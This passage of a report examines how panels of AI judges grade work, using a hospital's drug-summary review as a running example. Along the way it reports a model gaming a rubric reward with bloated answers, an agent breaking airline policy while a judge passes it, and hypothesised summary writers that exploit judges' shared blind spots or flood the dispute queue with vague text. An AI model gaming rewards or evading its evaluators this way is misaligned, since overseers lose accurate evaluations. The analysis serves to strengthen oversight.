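The editor never saw human scores. As a control, it rewrote 23 unselected criteria as well as the 23 selected ones. This tested whether clearer writing or extra examples in general could explain any gain. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses and tests in advance, and counted a rise in agreement only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

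| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with the control | Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, and the measure of agreement with people varies by dataset. On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria noticeably increased agreement among the judges, while rewriting other criteria barely did. Disagreement therefore showed where the judges were reading the rubric differently.

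However, the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. The 95% interval for the change in correlation runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so even the upper end would be a small gain from a starting correlation of about 0.50. Rewriting the control criteria gave slightly higher agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones on all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance.

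Han and Kim convincingly explain that the judges' disagreement alone shows an editor that a criterion has several readings, but not which one people intended. Suppose the hospital's judges disagree about whether a summary mentions "serious side effects". An editor might define these as effects that require hospital treatment, when the hospital's doctors also meant effects that make patients stop taking the drug. The judges would then agree on an answer to the wrong question. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using some human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

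The other two datasets showed no qualifying effect. On HealthBench, agreement with people fell by 0.023, but the drop was not significant after a correction for the nine comparisons. The rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases, which would have diluted any gain. None of those criteria had suitable examples to attach, so only their wording changed. On USR, the judges already agreed fairly well on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

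Han and Kim also tested the rubric after splitting it into a list of short criteria but before any rewriting. The split alone lowered alpha slightly on SummEval (from 0.577 to 0.556) and HealthBench (from 0.375 to 0.358), and hardly changed it on USR. Splitting a vague rubric can leave each item just as vague, and may give judges more wording to interpret differently.

This experiment still differs from the loop in three ways. It rewrites disputed criteria but does not break them down further. It chooses criteria that cause trouble across a dataset, whereas the loop chooses individual disputed items. In the final test, each judge gave one score for a whole quality, such as coherence, without answering the listed criteria one by one. The results support using disagreement to find unclear wording, but they do not show whether sub-questions would have resolved the disputes.

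The panel may also have favoured the editor's wording. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so the editor may have made changes that those judges tended to read in the same way.

One example from the preparations shows how a narrow question can go wrong. A HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of two questions should fail, but then marked the criterion as met, apparently treating "yes, it asks questions" as "yes, it passes". GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Sub-questions are safer if "yes" always means that the work passes.

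### Where finer questions help

People agree more when they judge facts that they can compare with a specific part of the source, such as a dosage or the length of a trial. This is the best-supported use of finer questions, although nobody has shown directly that people judge these facts more accurately separately than as part of the whole text. AI judges' accuracy improves most clearly when they check for a list of facts from the source, which helps them find omissions. Splitting a question into separate criteria may also help when it contains many difficult decisions.

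The hospital should keep questions about relevance, emphasis and overall reasoning whole. A narrow question can settle the matter if a judge rejects the blood-pressure summary because of a wrong figure, but separate verdicts on each sentence could miss the problem if the judge thinks the summary as a whole makes the drug sound better than it is.

The hospital should test its sub-questions on summaries with known faults and record both how often the judges agree and how often they find the faults.

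## Combining the sub-answers, and how disagreement can disappear on the way

After the judges answer the sub-questions, the hospital has to combine the answers into one verdict on the summary. The rule it uses can decide that verdict and can also remove a disagreement from the record even though the judges still disagree.

### Choosing a rule

Suppose the panel checks four parts of a summary. It passes the figures, the side effects and the coverage of trials, but finds the conclusion stronger than the trials support. Three common rules combine these answers differently.

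| Rule | Verdict on this summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every part must pass | Reject | One mistaken "no" sinks a sound summary |
| Weighted sum (25 points per part, pass mark 70) | Accept, with 75 points | Good marks on easy parts can make up for a serious fault |
| A judge sees the answers and gives a fresh whole-question verdict | Depends on the judge | The judge may ignore the answers |

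A panel also has to combine its judges' answers to each part, usually by majority vote. Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *AsymmetryZero*, describe a typical system for grading AI work. A criterion passes if more than half the judges pass it, and the score is

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is 1 if the criterion passed and 0 if it failed, and each w is the criterion's weight. The work passes if S reaches a set threshold.

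The hospital could also combine the answers in the opposite order, which can reverse the verdict. Each judge would first reach a conclusion from their own answers, and the panel would then vote on those conclusions.

### When majorities contradict each other

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges vote as follows.

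| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant loses if the court votes on the premises and wins if it votes on the conclusion. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*.

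With three premises, majority votes on each one can even approve a summary that every judge would reject. Suppose judge A thinks the summary's figures are wrong, B thinks it leaves out a serious side effect, and C thinks its conclusion is too strong. Each judge accepts the other two parts, so every part passes 2–1 and the hospital accepts the summary.

List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the problem completely while meeting three conditions:

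- It works for any consistent set of answers the judges might give.
- It treats all the judges equally.
- It treats all the questions alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same answer.

Any rule that meets all three requirements will sometimes leave the group with answers that are incomplete or contradict each other. To avoid this, a panel has to relax at least one of them. It could let one person decide, as in arbitration, or settle the parts first and accept whatever conclusion follows from them. Discussion might also bring the judges' views close enough together for the majorities to be consistent, but nothing guarantees this.

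The panel can also require more than a simple majority and leave some questions undecided. If there are k questions, including the original one, answers backed by more than (k − 1)/k of the judges never contradict each other. With six sub-questions, that means more than six-sevenths of the judges, so a panel of seven or fewer would have to be unanimous.

The loop already does something similar, because it keeps splitting a question until the judges agree on every part. If all three judges pass every part, none of those parts gives any judge a reason to reject the summary. The dilemma returns when the hospital runs out of budget and settles the remaining parts by majority, or when it sets a threshold that accepts 2–1 splits.

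### Which vote is more often right

Suppose a summary is sound only if both of its parts are sound, and each of three judges is right about each part 80% of the time, independently of the others. The two orders of voting then perform as follows.

| Summary | Vote on the parts | Vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts sound | Accepts 80% | Accepts 70% |
| One part faulty | Rejects 91% | Rejects 93% |

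Voting on the parts is much better at accepting sound summaries because the panel corrects individual judges' mistakes before they affect the conclusion. Voting on the whole is slightly better at rejecting faulty summaries, but partly by luck, since a judge who misses the real fault may reject the summary for a fault that isn't there.

This fits the theoretical work. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, find that voting on the parts is usually more reliable, but that voting on the whole is sometimes better if a right answer counts even when the reasons for it are wrong. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) argue that groups often need correct reasons as well as a correct decision, and favour voting on the parts for that purpose. A hospital that returns faulty summaries for correction needs to know what to correct, so it should usually vote on the parts.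 The case for doing so is weaker if the hospital only wants to keep faulty summaries away from doctors.

### How small errors build up

A judge who is right about each part 95% of the time will get all parts of a ten-part question right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), if the errors are independent.

How much this matters depends on the rule. The table compares a sound summary with one that has a fault in a single part.

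| Rule for ten parts | Accepts the sound summary | Accepts the faulty summary |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, every part must pass | 60% | 3% |
| One judge, at least eight must pass | 99% | 93% |
| Majority of three judges on each part, every part must pass | 93% | 0.7% |

If two failures are allowed, nearly all the sound summaries pass, but so do nearly all those with one fault. Adding judges works much better but takes three times as much work. It works this well only if the judges make different mistakes, and AI models often make the same ones.

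The assumption of 95% accuracy may also be too high. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two AI judges on 931 criteria for research reports by three AI systems. The judges agreed 75% to 83% of the time, depending on the system. If they were equally accurate and made independent errors, each would have been right about 86% to 91% of the time. A judge with that accuracy would get all ten parts right only 21% to 37% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been about what a criterion meant rather than mistakes, but a panel would still have to deal with them.

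### When easy parts make up for a serious fault

Averaging the sub-answers reduces the effect of small errors because a high score on one part can offset a low score on another. This is reasonable when the parts are all minor qualities, but dangerous when one is essential. For example, a medical answer that fails to tell someone to call an ambulance shouldn't regain the lost marks for advising them to drink water.

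*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how an AI model can learn to exploit this. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, using an AI judge's verdicts on a checklist as the reward. Some versions used identical criteria and differed only in the rule for combining the verdicts. Another AI judge then scored the answers against physician-written criteria that training hadn't used.

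| Rule during training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria, each earning credit only if all its criteria pass | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 |

With the weighted sum, the model's score on the benchmark's detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on the physicians' criteria halved. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. The reward helps explain these results, since naming one more relevant item raised an answer's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting its most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither making answers 42% shorter nor changing the weights helped much.

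The other two rules recovered only about a third of the loss, and they helped much less on science questions. The experiment also doesn't test a panel judging finished work. A model in training has thousands of chances to discover which criteria are easy to satisfy. A hospital is at greatest risk if the model that writes its summaries was trained on the same rubric the hospital uses to judge them.

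For ordinary comparisons, the combining rule may matter much less. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the verdicts on individual criteria fixed and tested four ways of weighting and grouping them to pick the better of two answers. Accuracy stayed between 71.3% and 73.3% for both AI judges tested. When most criteria favour the same answer, that answer wins under almost any set of weights. But none of the four schemes required every criterion to pass, and average accuracy over many pairs is weak evidence about the close calls that divide a panel.

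Qian and colleagues also found a risk in working from the top down. They planted faults in answers and had a judge first choose which branches of the rubric might contain a fault, then check only those. When the faults were spread over several branches, one judge identified exactly the right faults 16.4% of the time, down from 23.9% when it checked every criterion. The other judge's rate fell from 40.6% to 38.5%. A judge that wrongly cleared a branch never checked the criteria under it. A panel that splits only disputed questions takes the same risk whenever it agrees too early. Judges did better when they checked every criterion and could see which broader heading it belonged to, and the hospital could easily do the same.

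### Dissent that vanishes in the total

A criterion that passes 3–2 earns as many points as one that passes 5–0, so the final score doesn't show how divided the judges were. Looram and colleagues measured how much this can hide by having two panels grade the same work, one of five large AI models and the other of five small ones.

The panels reached the same majority verdict on about 84% of criteria. The small models split 3–2 on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large models. Yet both panels gave exactly the same score to 70% to 87% of tasks, depending on which AI system had done the work. This is probably partly because the tasks were hard. Two of the four systems earned only about 13% to 15% of the available points, so many of their tasks may have scored zero with either panel. On a few tasks the panels' scores were far apart, by as much as 100 points out of 100 in one set of results.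 There were no human verdicts to show which panel was right.

Majority voting can also discard the correct answer. *Cherry-pick Override*, the study of AI judges that gave one-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, examined 27 such mistakes by a three-judge panel. In 14 of them, all three judges chose the same wrong side. In the other 13, one judge declined to take a side and the other two outvoted it. Reporting only the majority verdict would have hidden this disagreement, which was a warning sign in almost half of the mistakes.

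### Agreeing about the parts but not the whole

A judge can also be on the winning side of every vote and still have its overall view rejected, if the judges see the same strengths and weaknesses but give them different weight. *JudgeProfile* studied this with 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. For each pair, 21 AI judges chose the better answer and separately said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy. The study asked every attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counted a judge's reply only if it was the same both times.

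The main analysis left out two small models that favoured whichever answer came second. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attributes when they chose the same winner, and still on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred answer A and eleven preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found A more insightful, so they apparently disagreed about which quality mattered more.

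The pattern also held where judges disagreed most. On the 11,524 pairs where at least a third of the judges were in the minority, two judges chose the same winner only 49.8% of the time but agreed on 84.3% of attributes. These pairs most closely match the items a disagreement trigger would select.

A small study with people had similar results. Seven raters judged 23 pairs, 21 of which had divided the AI judges. On those 21, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. But the researchers chose the cases and asked about only two or three attributes in each, so the figures don't show how often people agree on attributes but disagree on the winner.

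*JudgeProfile* also looked at cases in which two judges had consistent views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed about at least one attribute. So judges who agreed on every measured part disagreed about the whole only about a third less often. The 14.5% figure drops to about 12% without the two weak judges, and to 7.5% with all 21 judges if the minimum is raised to 40 shared attributes. Some of the remaining disputes may therefore come from attributes on which a judge had no consistent view.

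High average agreement also hides exceptions. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed much more often on easily visible qualities such as length. Judges also tended to agree least on the attributes that best predicted their choices. For a hospital worried about accuracy, many disputes will still be about the sub-answers.

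The finding also depends on counting only consistent replies. When judges chose different winners, both gave a consistent reply on only about 22% of attributes. With a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7%, so agreement was no longer higher on attributes. A panel that asks each sub-question once may see much more disagreement about the sub-answers than *JudgeProfile* reports.

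There is still good evidence that judges have different priorities. The study estimated how much weight each judge gave each attribute. These weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. Differences in what judges saw seemed to matter too. A model that predicted a judge's choices from its attribute replies was right 82.2% of the time. Using another judge's weights reduced this to 79.9%, and using another judge's replies reduced it to 73.9%. The two substitutions aren't equally large changes, so the drops in accuracy don't measure how much each cause contributes to disagreement, but they are a reason not to treat every dispute as a matter of priorities.

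### Who chooses the weights

Suppose all three judges agree that a summary is accurate, mentions the side effects and has a suitably cautious conclusion, but gets no points for completeness because it leaves out one small trial. Judge A would make completeness worth 10 points out of 100, and Judge C would make it worth 40. The summary would then score 90 by A's standards and 60 by C's, so with a pass mark of 75 it would pass by A's and fail by C's. If the hospital's rubric makes completeness worth 20 points, the summary scores 80 and passes.

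The hospital's records then show that all three judges agreed on every part and that the summary passed comfortably, but C still thinks the summary is unreliable. The weights settled the dispute in A's favour, although nobody asked the panel to vote on them.

This can be legitimate. In the contract case, the law tells the judges which findings make someone liable, and they may not substitute their own priorities. A hospital can likewise decide how complete a summary must be and ask its judges only whether each one meets that standard. It should choose the weights before the judges see the summary, apply them to every similar summary, and make someone entitled to set the policy responsible for them. It should also present the result as the hospital's policy applied to agreed facts, not as a unanimous opinion that the summary is good.

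Weights are much harder to defend if someone chose them after seeing the votes, or if nobody really chose them at all. Equal weights, which may look neutral, let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one, as *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out. They also count the same quality several times if the criteria overlap. If a rubric scores a summary separately for being "clear", "readable" and "well organised", good writing could earn three times as many points as getting the figures right.

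Numerical scores can distort the weights even further, a problem that yes-or-no answers avoid. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have unequal effects, because an AI judge separates good work from bad more sharply on some than on others. Suppose a judge scores side effects at 0.9 when a summary mentions them and 0.1 when it doesn't, but scores the conclusion at 0.6 when it is sound and 0.4 when it isn't. Mentioning side effects then counts four times as much as getting the conclusion right.

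The hospital could instead learn weights from past decisions. In *JudgeProfile*, learning the weights raised the judges' average agreement with the datasets' labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing any of their attribute replies. But the labels reflected different priorities in different datasets. Choosing the longer answer matched the labels 79% of the time in one dataset and only 27% in another. Learned weights therefore reproduce the priorities of whoever made the earlier decisions, and the hospital still has to decide whether it shares them.

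### Judgment calls and evidence that fails together

Experts can also disagree about the parts, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, though the examples so far have assumed that each part has a fairly clear answer. Someone assessing whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different model is, and getting this wrong could invalidate the whole assessment.

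Their condition for decomposition to help is that each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose a judge answers the whole question correctly 70% of the time and each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and every answer has to be right, breaking the question down lowers the success rate to 60%. The judge would need to be right about 96.5% of the time on each part to match the original 70%. Lower accuracy on each part is enough if several judges check it, or if the conclusion would still hold despite a few mistakes.

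Bowkis and colleagues also warn that the parts may not be independent. They imagine ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe. Together the papers look like strong evidence, but all ten may rely on the same theory of how such systems behave, so an error in that theory would undermine them all.

As a made-up example, suppose the system starts with a 50% chance of being dangerous, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers reduce the risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, which would make all ten worthless and leave the risk at 50%. The overall risk is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even if nobody misjudged any single paper.

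Errors that occur together do not always harm the final verdict. In the earlier example with ten parts, if a single lapse caused all of a judge's mistakes, the judge would get all ten parts right 95% of the time instead of 60%. The danger is counting ten answers as ten separate reasons for confidence when they amount to one or two.

Bowkis and colleagues list three reasons why answers may share errors. The AI systems that produce the research may have the same training, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and the studies may use the same methods. Some of these links are easy to spot, but others will be unknown. Relying on a few key papers makes the evidence easier to combine, but the conclusion then depends heavily on whoever picks them. Existing methods such as debate mostly assume that sub-answers combine through simple logic, so they don't solve the problem.

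As a precaution, the hospital can ask what single mistake would change several answers at once. If eight of the twelve blood-pressure trials used the same faulty monitor, their favourable results shouldn't count as eight independent findings. The hospital should add a sub-question about the monitor and answer it before counting the trials.

### Keeping track of the dispute

The hospital should keep each judge's answer to every part, along with that judge's first verdict. This takes almost no extra work and lets the hospital recalculate the result later under other rules and weights. If the verdict changes when one weight moves from 20 to 30, the hospital should examine that weight as closely as the summary. The record also shows when the panel faces the discursive dilemma, in which every part has passed but only a minority of judges passed all of them. The panel is then about to accept a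 summary that most of its members have reason to reject.

Next, the hospital can show the judges the answers to the sub-questions, but not the combined result, and ask for a new verdict on the whole question. With 20 disputed summaries and three judges, this takes 60 judgments, compared with 360 for the sub-questions. If the new verdict differs from the combined one, the hospital shouldn't assume that either is right. The judges may have noticed something the sub-questions missed, or they may be ignoring their own answers, as the AI judges in *Cherry-pick Override* often did. Asking the hospital's judges to explain the difference will usually help show which happened.

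The final report should then say what happened to the original disagreement.

| What happened | Sign in the records | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence settled it | The dissenter changed an answer and named the evidence | The evidence |
| The majority outvoted someone | A part passed or failed on a split vote | The split, and whether the other answer would change the verdict |
| The weights settled it | The judges agree on the parts but not on the whole | The weights, and the verdict under the dissenter's weights |
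| The sub-questions missed it | Every part passes, but a judge names a fault that none of them covers | The fault, as a possible new sub-question |

For the summary that scored 80, the hospital could write: "We accepted this summary under our standard weights. All three judges agree that it omits one small trial, and one judge considers the omission serious enough to reject the summary." A doctor who needs complete evidence can then read the missing trial before relying on the summary.

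## Errors on which all overseers agree

The method can't catch errors on which all overseers agree, because it breaks down a question only when they disagree. This is the main objection to the method, and how serious it is depends on how often overseers make the same mistake.

### How many errors agreement can hide

Suppose three judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three are wrong on 0.1³, or 0.1%, of questions, and all three are right on 0.9³, or 72.9%. They split on the remaining 27%.

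Now suppose the judges also share a flaw, such as not knowing that a common blood-pressure monitor gives false readings. All three err on 5% of items because of this flaw, and their errors on the rest are independent. The rate of agreed errors rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, but the split rate falls only to 0.95 × 0.27, or 25.7%.

The flaw also makes each judge less accurate overall. In the last column of the table, the judges are more accurate on the other 95% of items, which offsets this effect and keeps each judge's overall error rate at 10%.

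| | Independent errors | Shared flaw | Shared flaw, same accuracy as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge is wrong | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| The panel splits | 27% | 25.7% | 14.2% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 0.1% | 6.9% | 5.8% |

A hospital that tracked only the split rate would hardly notice the flaw in the second column. In the third column, it would see half as many disputes and might conclude that its panel had become more reliable.

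The same figures show the most that decomposition could achieve if it settled every dispute correctly. With independent errors, it would cut the panel's error rate from 2.8% under majority voting to 0.1%. With the shared flaw in the second column, it would cut the rate only from 7.7% to 5.1%, because two-thirds of the wrong majority verdicts are unanimous and so would not be broken down.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

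*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured shared errors directly by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

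Disagreement was still a useful warning. The majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. About 29 of the panel's 280 wrong majority verdicts were unanimous, so flagging every item with any dissent would have caught roughly 90% of the wrong verdicts. However, it would also have sent 68% of all items to further work. Three judges drawn from the same panel would be unanimous more often, so the same rule would miss more errors.

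The study's title refers to a standard way to express how much independent information a panel provides:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the result to 1.9, and so did asking all nine to reason step by step.

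Newer judges are more accurate, but they share a larger fraction of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the judges made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, the three together provide 1.4 effective votes.

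Stronger judges make fewer agreed errors than weaker ones, even though their errors are more correlated. At an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two strong judges are both wrong on about 4.8% of items. The small open models in the same study were wrong 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, so two of them would both be wrong on about 16%. But when one strong judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the small models.

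Two earlier studies found the same trend across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

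Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Like Kim and colleagues, they relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for open-ended work.

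Errors also matter when a judge shares them with the model it supervises. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the leniency. Still, a hospital has reason to avoid judging its summaries with models closely related to the one that wrote them.

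### Agreement on the wrong qualities

Judges can also agree because they all respond to a quality that people care less about. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two AI judges | Two people | An AI judge and a person |
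|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as strong. On checkable requirements, it was 88% as strong. Random mistakes can't explain the gap on the first two qualities, because they would also have lowered the judges' agreement with each other.

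Mukherjee and colleagues then averaged the scores of larger and larger groups of judges. On checkable requirements, two judges together tracked the human ratings better than another person did. On the other two qualities, even all five judges together did worse than another person, and by extrapolation, so would any number of similar judges. The study has only one checkable quality, and it measures agreement with people, who can also be wrong. But it suggests that a hospital should trust a unanimous AI panel more on a summary's dosages than on whether the summary gives a fair impression.

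In an example from *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), AI judges assessed an investor pitch for a Chinese company that would tutor schoolchildren for profit. The judges all overlooked that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the pitch 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3, praising its professional tone and clear projections.

Song and colleagues then had each judge write down relevant knowledge and its own likely biases before scoring. Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5, GPT-5.1's was 3.7, and Gemini's stayed at 9.9. A rule that breaks down questions when judges disagree would now select this one, although Gemini still missed the problem.

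Across a larger set of writing tasks, this procedure lowered the correlation between judges' scores from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was superficial, which is plausible. But each judge also wrote its own rubric in this test, and the researchers found elsewhere that much of the judges' agreement comes from sharing a rubric. Some of the new disagreement may therefore come from different criteria rather than newly discovered faults.

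### What a different kind of evaluator adds

An evaluator that uses different evidence can expose an error that several AI judges would miss. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from airline and shop customers. The agent should refuse some of these requests. In one case, it cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy, and an AI judge that read the polite conversation passed the agent.

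Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 conversations and found 11 such forbidden changes to the database. Im compared AI judges with a simple rule that does not use AI. The rule fails a conversation if the database changed when it should not have, or stayed the same when it should have changed.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
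| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the written policy | 0 | 40 |
| Rule-based check | 0 | 2 |

The rule's perfect score overstates how well it works, because someone had already specified whether each request should lead to a change, and these 11 errors were defined partly by an unexpected change. The rule also missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing data, mostly because it doesn't check whether an expected change has the right content.

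Even so, a varied panel can raise disputes that rerunning one model would miss. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, so a second run would have raised a dispute on fewer than 2% of conversations. The model disagreed with the rule on 21.8%, including all 11 forbidden changes, which it had passed. For the hospital, a program could similarly compare the number of trials in each summary with the number in its source folder and raise a dispute whenever they differ.

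### How training can make agreed errors more common

The warning from Bowkis and colleagues about training on human approval applies equally when a developer rewards a model for a panel's approval.

Suppose 10% of a model's summaries have faults that at least one judge would notice, and another 5% have faults that none would. Training halves the noticeable faults four times, to about 0.6%, but doesn't affect the others, because they never lower the model's reward. The total error rate falls from 15% to 5.6%, but the share of errors that cause no dispute rises from a third to 89%. Disagreement is then nearly useless for deciding which questions to break down, even though the falling number of disputes makes the system look safe.

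The outcome is worse if the model can trade errors that divide the judges for errors that all of them miss. It might learn to replace an honest "the evidence is mixed", which divides the judges, with a confident claim that all of them accept. The loop could strengthen this incentive, because judges who disagree examine the summary more closely and are more likely to find the fault. The model is therefore penalized more for a mistake that divides the judges than for one that fools them all.

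No known experiment has trained a model against a disagreement trigger, so this argument is untested as a whole, but the closest experiments have measured parts of it. In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, a single AI judge's approval kept rising after the share of correct solutions had started to fall. Hossain and colleagues showed that shared errors can survive a filter that keeps only items on which judges agree, and then enter another model's training data. When at least 20% of the labels were wrong, small models trained on the filtered data had a weaker preference for better answers, but the change in how often they chose the better answer was within the range of chance.

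### Disputes that use up the budget

A model could also weaken the loop by causing too many disputes. Suppose the hospital can break down only 20 of every 100 summaries, and judges normally disagree about 20. If the model starts writing in vague language that judges interpret differently, the number of disputes might rise to 60. If the hospital then chooses among them at random, a summary with a serious, disputed fault has only a one in three chance of being broken down.

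Training could favour vague writing even if the model isn't scheming, provided the hospital settles leftover disputes by majority vote and the majority usually approves. Nobody has demonstrated this problem with a panel of this kind, but Im measured a related problem with the judges. When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol marked 40 of 55 correct conversations as failures. A judge that strict could fill the hospital's queue even if the model wrote clearly.

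The hospital can remove most of the incentive by accepting a disputed summary only after someone resolves the dispute. Vague writing then delays approval instead of making it easier. The rule also delays sound summaries, so the hospital should track how many disputes each model causes and return unclear summaries for rewriting before breaking them down.

### Varied panels and planted errors

Using judges from different companies or with different designs often doesn't prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no reasoning. The study compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with the verdicts of three ordinary language models on the same items. The three models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters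 had disagreed on most of these items, so some of Jev's "errors" may be defensible, but the judges clearly did not provide independent checks.

Mixing strong and weak models helps more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for three leading models. One judge's dissent from a wrong verdict is enough to trigger a breakdown, so adding weaker models may improve the trigger even if it doesn't improve the majority vote. However, judges who are wrong on a third of items will also dissent from many correct verdicts.

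A low average correlation doesn't guarantee safety either. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges failed together on certain items. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 as the majority became less reliable. They recommend checking a panel against about 100 items with trusted labels and repeating the check when the judges or the task change.

Where trusted labels are scarce, the hospital can plant errors by changing a dosage or removing a trial in sound summaries, then mix the altered versions with ordinary work. If all three judges approve 8 of 40 altered summaries, the panel unanimously misses about 20% of such faults. Han and Kim ran a simple form of this test before their experiment, checking that each judge could distinguish 15 clearly good items from 15 clearly bad ones. Such obvious faults can expose a broken judge but not a subtle weakness. The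 study described earlier that removed facts from clinical notes did find a subtle weakness in all its AI judge designs, which were poor at noticing omissions.

Planted errors show how often the panel misses a fault, but not how many faults real summaries contain. They also include only faults that someone thought of, so they can't reveal a mistake that nobody at the hospital knows about.

### Auditing a random sample

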